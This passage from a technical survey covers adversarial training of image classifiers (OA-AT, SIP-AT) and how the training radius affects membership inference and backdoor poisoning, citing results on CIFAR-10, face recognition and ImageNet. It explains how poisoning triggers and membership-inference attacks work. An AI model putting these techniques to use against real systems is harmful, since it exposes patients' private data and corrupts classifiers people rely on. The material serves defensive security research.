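For an oracle-invariant change, the target is f(x), the output on the unaltered image. For an oracle-sensitive change, it is a mixture:

target = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ_ref)

Here δ_ref is a perturbation found at a reference radius at least as large as the maximum training radius, and δ is the same perturbation cut back to the current radius. The network's output at δ_ref stands in for a person's judgment.

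Suppose the network assigns a picture probabilities of 90% for frog and 10% for deer, and the perturbation δ_ref changes these to 30% and 70%. With α = 0.8, the target for frog is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, whereas TRADES would use 90%.

On CIFAR-10, training has a schedule:

1. For the first quarter of training, the radius is 4/255.
2. It then rises steadily and reaches 16/255 at the end. Up to 12/255, the method trains much like TRADES.
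3. Beyond 12/255, it alternates between the two kinds of change. During this phase, λ rises from 0 to 1 and α falls from 1 to 0.8 for the 18-layer network.

Each update also includes adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss before computing the gradient, so that the network does not depend on their exact values.

With α at 0.8, OA-AT reduces the weight on the original class in the training target but still favors that class. Even if the network assigns 100% probability to frog for the original image and 100% to deer for the perturbed one, the target is still 80% frog.

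### Results of OA-AT

The main baseline is TRADES with AWP, trained at 8/255. The gradient-free column combines Square Attack and RayS. Addepalli and colleagues prefer these attacks at 16/255 because they rarely make an image look like another class.

| Network and method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, baseline | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.23% |
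| 18 layers, OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.05% |
| Wide network, baseline | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
| Wide network, OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |

OA-AT improves robust accuracy at both radii and hardly changes clean accuracy. The smallest gain, one point at 8/255, is several times the variation between repeated runs. The 18-layer network's accuracy under GAMA, a strong gradient attack, rises from 33.47% to 36.01% at 12/255. Training takes about as long as for the baseline.

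The wide network's accuracy under attacks in other norms also rises, from 60.68% to 64.08% at an l2 radius of 0.5 and from 37.29% to 45.72% at an l1 radius of 5. Its accuracy on common corruptions rises by one point. Training up to a larger radius therefore does not necessarily weaken a network against other attacks, although OA-AT differs from the baseline in more than its radius.

Simply raising the radius to 16/255 works badly. With standard adversarial training, the 18-layer network's clean accuracy falls from 81.12% at 8/255 to 64.93% at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between labels, but their tests of simplified versions suggest that the schedule matters at least as much. The table gives results for the 18-layer network under GAMA.

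| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% |
| OA-AT, fixed radius of 16/255, same target for all changes | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% |
| OA-AT, rising radius, same target for all changes | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% |

The rising radius recovers 5.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.9 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. Treating the two kinds of change differently adds 3.1 and 0.9 points, the smaller share of the gain. These figures don't refute the explanation, because a rising radius also reduces the training time at radii where labels conflict.

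That treatment lowers accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points. Part of this loss may be intended, because scoring against the original label counts a correct change of answer as an error. Only human labels could distinguish these correct changes from real errors. Addepalli and colleagues considered such labels impractical and did not evaluate whether the network adopts the new class when people do. They do find that OA-AT's advantage over the baseline grows with image contrast, which fits the aim of resisting changes that leave the class intact.

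### Sparing the pixels that show the class

Redgrave and Czajka's salient information preserving adversarial training, or SIP-AT, takes another route. A mask M marks the values in an image that matter for its class, and training alters only the others:

δ′ = δ · (1 − M)

The mask is 1 at the marked values and 0 elsewhere. A person can create it by outlining the bird in a photograph, or it can come from a trained network. The network's mask covers the smallest set of values that account for half of the total gradient. Training then never requires the network to ignore a change to the marked values, though the attacker may alter any value at test time.

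On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with SIP-AT at radius 8/255 had 82.34% clean accuracy and 35.10% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, compared with 74.39% and 28.40% for standard adversarial training. With a wide network, SIP-AT raised clean accuracy from 83.85% to 86.07% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.52% to 36.50%. The 18-layer baseline is also weak. Addepalli and colleagues measured 81.12% and 48.58% for standard adversarial training with an 18-layer network at the same radius and under the same attack, so their network was 13 points more robust than the SIP-AT one at nearly the same clean accuracy.

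On the bird photographs, a 50-layer network had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy with automatic masks than with human ones. Its clean accuracy was 52.28% with human masks, 57.21% with automatic masks and 34.63% with standard adversarial training. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 5.04% with human masks, 1.64% with automatic masks and 4.59% with standard adversarial training.

Redgrave and Czajka designed the masks to recover clean accuracy, and they score altered images against the original labels. The masks remove only part of the conflict between labels, because they protect features already in the picture but don't stop an attacker from adding new ones beside them. If a perturbation adds antlers in the background above a frog, the mask does not cover them, and the training label is still "frog".

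## Training radius and attacks on privacy and training data

The attackers discussed so far alter an image and feed it to a trained network. Membership inference and backdoor poisoning target the training data instead, so the training radius affects them only by changing what the network learns. Radii are in the l-infinity norm unless another norm is given.

### How membership inference works

Learning that a record was in a model's training set can itself reveal private information. If a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, anyone who finds out that a person's record was used learns that the person was a patient there.

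Simple attacks work because networks tend to be more confident about their training images than about new ones. The attacker guesses that an image is in the training set if the network's confidence in the correct class is above a threshold. If 80% of training images and 50% of new images are above it, the attacker is right about 80% of the training images and 50% of the new ones. With equal numbers of each, the attack is 65% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing.

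Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial training helps the attacker because it fits the network to a whole ball around each training image rather than just the image, which gives each image more influence on the network. To test this, they removed ten CIFAR-10 images from the training set, one from each class, retrained the network, and measured how much its confidence on those images changed. They did this six times with different images. Confidence changed more in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one.

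An adversarially trained network also resists perturbations of its training images much better than perturbations of new ones. The attacker can exploit this by running PGD on an image before checking the network's confidence. For example, a network might have 99% confidence on a frog from the training set and 97% on a new frog, a difference too small to be useful. If PGD lowers these to 90% and 30%, the attacker can easily tell which frog was in the training set.

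### Attack accuracy by training radius

Song and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at three radii and compared them with an ordinary network. All four classified at least 99.99% of their unaltered training images correctly. The gaps in the table are differences between training and test accuracy, in percentage points. PGD used each network's own training radius, or 8/255 for the ordinary network. The second-to-last column gives the accuracy of membership inference based on the network's confidence on the original image, and the last column gives the accuracy when the image is altered by PGD.

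| Training radius | Clean gap | Gap under PGD | Inference, original image | Inference, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| 2/255 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 8.8 | 29.9 | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 12.7 | 49.5 | 74.9% | 75.7% |

Membership inference becomes more accurate as the training radius grows. The attacker needs only a rough idea of that radius. Against face-recognition networks trained at a radius of 8/255, the attack worked best at 9/255 and 10/255.

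Both gaps also widen with the radius, so the table alone cannot separate the two effects. An even simpler attack, which guesses "member" whenever the network classifies an image correctly, gives an idea of how much the gap could explain. Its accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, so on original images it would be 52.5% accurate against the ordinary network and 56.4% against the network trained at 8/255. The wider gap in clean accuracy therefore explains only a small part of the increase.

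On images altered by PGD, the same attack would be 58.9% accurate at 2/255, 64.9% at 4/255 and 74.7% at 8/255. The 8/255 figure is one point below the best result in the table, so at that radius, knowing whether the network withstands PGD on an image is almost as useful to the attacker as knowing the network's exact confidence.

### Separating the radius from the accuracy gap

Some experiments keep the radius at 8/255 and change the gap. Song and colleagues trained networks using adversarial examples for only some of the training images, and trained another network with TRADES.

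| Training at 8/255 | Clean gap | Gap under PGD | Inference, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on half of the images | 12.2 | 32.6 | 66.36% |
| PGD on three quarters | 13.3 | 42.7 | 72.22% |
| PGD on all images | 12.7 | 49.5 | 75.67% |
| TRADES | 11.5 | 29.6 | 67.08% |

The clean gap hardly changes, but the accuracy of membership inference varies by nine points and is highest where the gap under PGD is widest. In the first two rows, fewer images were trained with a perturbation ball around them, which alone could reduce the leak. TRADES is a better comparison because it searches around every image. Its test accuracy under PGD is almost the same as that of standard adversarial training (46.50% against 46.61%), but it leaks less about its training data.

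Reducing the gap can also make membership inference less accurate. Song and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the network's outputs on original and altered images similar. For face recognition at a radius of 8/255, the gap under PGD fell from 21 points to 11, and the accuracy of membership inference fell from 68.83% to 63.14%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the gap at a radius of 0.1 fell from 29 points to 3, and inference accuracy fell from 64.49% to 51.49%, close to guessing. The penalty also lowered the Fashion-MNIST network's clean test accuracy by four points.

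The clean gap is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Song and colleagues used a certified training method with much smaller radii on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table shows inference from the original images.

| Training radius | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% | 71.80% | 71.50% |
| 0.25/255 | 100% | 73.10% | 76.13% |
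| 0.5/255 | 99.98% | 69.29% | 77.06% |
| 0.75/255 | 100% | 65.25% | 77.99% |
| 1/255 | 99.78% | 63.96% | 76.30% |
| 1.25/255 | 98.46% | 61.79% | 74.07% |
| 1.5/255 | 96.33% | 60.97% | 71.08% |

The network trained with a radius of 0.25/255 has a clean generalisation gap about one point smaller than the ordinarily trained network, but membership inference is nearly five points more accurate against it. This supports the idea that fitting a ball around each image reveals membership even when the network generalises just as well, although the two networks also differ in their training method.

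Beyond 0.75/255, inference becomes less accurate, even though the clean gap is widest at 1.25/255. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to the network's limited capacity. At larger radii, it can no longer fit all its training images, so those images stand out less. Networks also underfit the full Fashion-MNIST training set when trained with three certified methods at a radius of 0.1, reaching training accuracies of only 75% to 90%. Inference was at most 52.67% accurate against these networks, compared with 57.12% against the ordinary network. This result is an exception to the paper's general conclusion that all six training methods it tested increase the risk.

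A larger training radius therefore increases the privacy leak mainly while the network can still fit the perturbation balls around its training images. Early stopping, the usual remedy for robust overfitting, should reduce the leak.

### Average accuracy and individual risk

These results use average accuracy, which can hide large differences in risk. Suppose one attack flags half of the members and no non-members, while another flags all of the members and half of the non-members. Both are 75% accurate, but only the first identifies any members with certainty.

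*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) warns that aggregate results can severely understate privacy risk, and proposes a separate risk score for each record. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains that more recent work measures how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. The averages in the 2019 experiments do not show how this number changes with the training radius.

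### How backdoor poisoning works

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds a chosen pattern, called a trigger, to some training images. The network learns to associate the trigger with a target class, so it predicts that class when the trigger appears but behaves normally on ordinary images. For example, an attacker might put a small sticker on some training pictures of stop signs and label them as speed-limit signs. The same sticker on a real stop sign could then cause a car's classifier to classify it as a speed-limit sign.

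This is a dirty-label attack, because the poisoned images have wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Their labels are correct, so the poisoning is harder to notice, but the network is less likely to learn the trigger. The success rate of either attack is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

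Adversarial training could weaken a backdoor by training the network to ignore changes such as the trigger. It could also strengthen one, because a network that can no longer rely on fragile features may depend more on a trigger that survives the perturbations.

### Evidence that adversarial training strengthens backdoors

Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), tested a clean-label attack that used a sticker in the bottom-right corner of the image. The sticker measured 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They poisoned 5% of the training images. Their main experiments used one training radius for each dataset.

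| Dataset | Training radius | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Other triggers gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 31.1% of the time with ordinary training and 69.8% with adversarial training. Interval bound propagation, the certified method, raised the success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%.

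Weng and colleagues explain this with maps of the pixels that most affect a network's prediction. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that people can recognise, and a sticker is a clear feature that always appears with the target class. The explanation doesn't fit every trigger they tried. One trigger removes the blue from a small region, which doesn't stand out to people, but adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. A review from NeurIPS, which published the paper, suggested the narrower claim that robust networks rely on different features and so are more likely to pick up triggers that are consistent with the class.

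One radius per dataset cannot show a trend, but a supplement by Weng and colleagues reports a second radius for each, using ten PGD steps. On MNIST, the success rate was 37.7% at 0.15 and 67.2% at 0.3, but 57.7% at 0.3 with 20 steps, so the PGD search also affects the result. On CIFAR-10, it was 100% at both 8/255 and 16/255, so it could not increase. On ImageNet, it was 72.1% at 8/255 and 70.2% at 16/255. Weng and colleagues advise against comparing these radii with each other, since a larger radius does not necessarily produce a more robust network. The results support their comparison with ordinary training, as do further experiments with l2 perturbations.

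The effect on other defences was mixed. One method reconstructs likely triggers from a finished network and then trains the network to ignore them. With a complex watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate to 39.3% for an ordinary network and 1.2% for an adversarially trained one. Two methods that detect poisoned training images did badly with adversarial training. About half of the CIFAR-10 images they removed were poisoned, which is no better than picking at random from the target class, because the poisoned images made up 5% of the training set, or half of that class. But Weng and colleagues compared clean-label attacks on adversarially trained networks with dirty-label attacks on ordinary ones, so the harder attack may explain some of the difference.

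### Evidence that it can remove them

Gao, Wu and colleagues tested more triggers and training radii in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Their l-infinity radii ranged from 4/255 to 16/255 and their l2 radii from 64/255 to 512/255, or about 0.25 to 2. They also tried spatial training, in which the search moves pixels instead of changing their values. Its radius limits the parameters of the movement, so it is not comparable with the l-infinity and l2 radii.

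The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for four of the six triggers.

| Trigger | Images poisoned | l-infinity training | Spatial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | 0.5% | About 100% success at 12/255, near 0% at 16/255 | Near 0% at 0.025 |
| Faint cartoon over the whole image | 5% | Near 0% at 4/255 | Not removed, even at 0.1 |
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 1% | Near 0% at 12/255 | Not removed |
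| Smooth warping of the whole image | 5% | Easily removed | Easily removed |

The checkerboard trigger's success rate rises with the l-infinity radius up to 12/255 and collapses at 16/255. Clean accuracy is about 80% at 12/255 and 70% at 16/255. Spatial training removes the trigger, probably because moving the pixels distorts the checkerboard, and clean accuracy is about 85%.

Faint patterns are easier to remove with l-infinity training. The cartoon makes up 10% of each poisoned image, so where it is white, it raises a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.55, a change of about 13/255. A perturbation of 4/255 can cancel almost a third of this change but hardly affects a black and white checkerboard.

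Adversarial perturbations protected against the cartoon trigger much better than random noise did. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in a preprint with the same title, compared adversarial training at radius 4/255 with training on random noise, where both gave a clean accuracy of about 87%. The trigger succeeded 4.56% of the time after adversarial training and 56.86% of the time after training on noise.

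Since a defender rarely knows the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined spatial and l-infinity training. In the preprint, this lowered the average success rate of seven CIFAR-10 attacks from 97.24% to 2.44%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. They also designed a poisoning attack to target l-infinity training. It succeeded less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 48.68% against ordinary training. They suspect it failed because its optimisation problem is so difficult. They tested the attack only at a training radius of 8/255, so the results don't show how the radius affects it.

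### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in triggers and perturbations explain much of the disagreement. Both studies find that l-infinity training at moderate radii strengthens small patch triggers. Weng and colleagues concentrated on stickers and did not test spatial training, while most of the successful defences in the later study involve faint whole-image triggers or spatial training. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises the literature as finding that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors, but this holds only for some triggers.

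The studies still conflict on small patches at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the clean-label attack succeeded 100% of the time in Weng and colleagues' study and almost never in Gao and colleagues' later one. The norm, radius and trigger size were the same in both, so they can't explain the difference, but Weng and colleagues poisoned half of the target class and Gao and colleagues only a twentieth.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) shows how much the poisoning rate could matter in a simplified linear model. The trigger strength needed for a given success rate is proportional to 1/√π, where π is the share of poisoned data. With a tenth as many poisoned images, the trigger would have to be about 3.2 (√10) times as strong. Networks that learn their own features need a weaker trigger at every share. The analysis does not cover adversarial training, and the two studies also used different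 networks, so the poisoning rate is only a plausible explanation.

Gao and colleagues also saw the collapse at only one radius, 16/255, the largest they tested. A perturbation of that size doesn't hide a checkerboard trigger, so the network may have failed to learn the trigger because it was learning less overall, as its lower clean accuracy suggests. Testing this would require varying the radius and the poisoning rate together on the same network.

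Newer backdoors may respond to adversarial training in yet another way. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) uses a special kind of adversarial perturbation as the trigger, and adversarial training did not lower the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with any of three network architectures.
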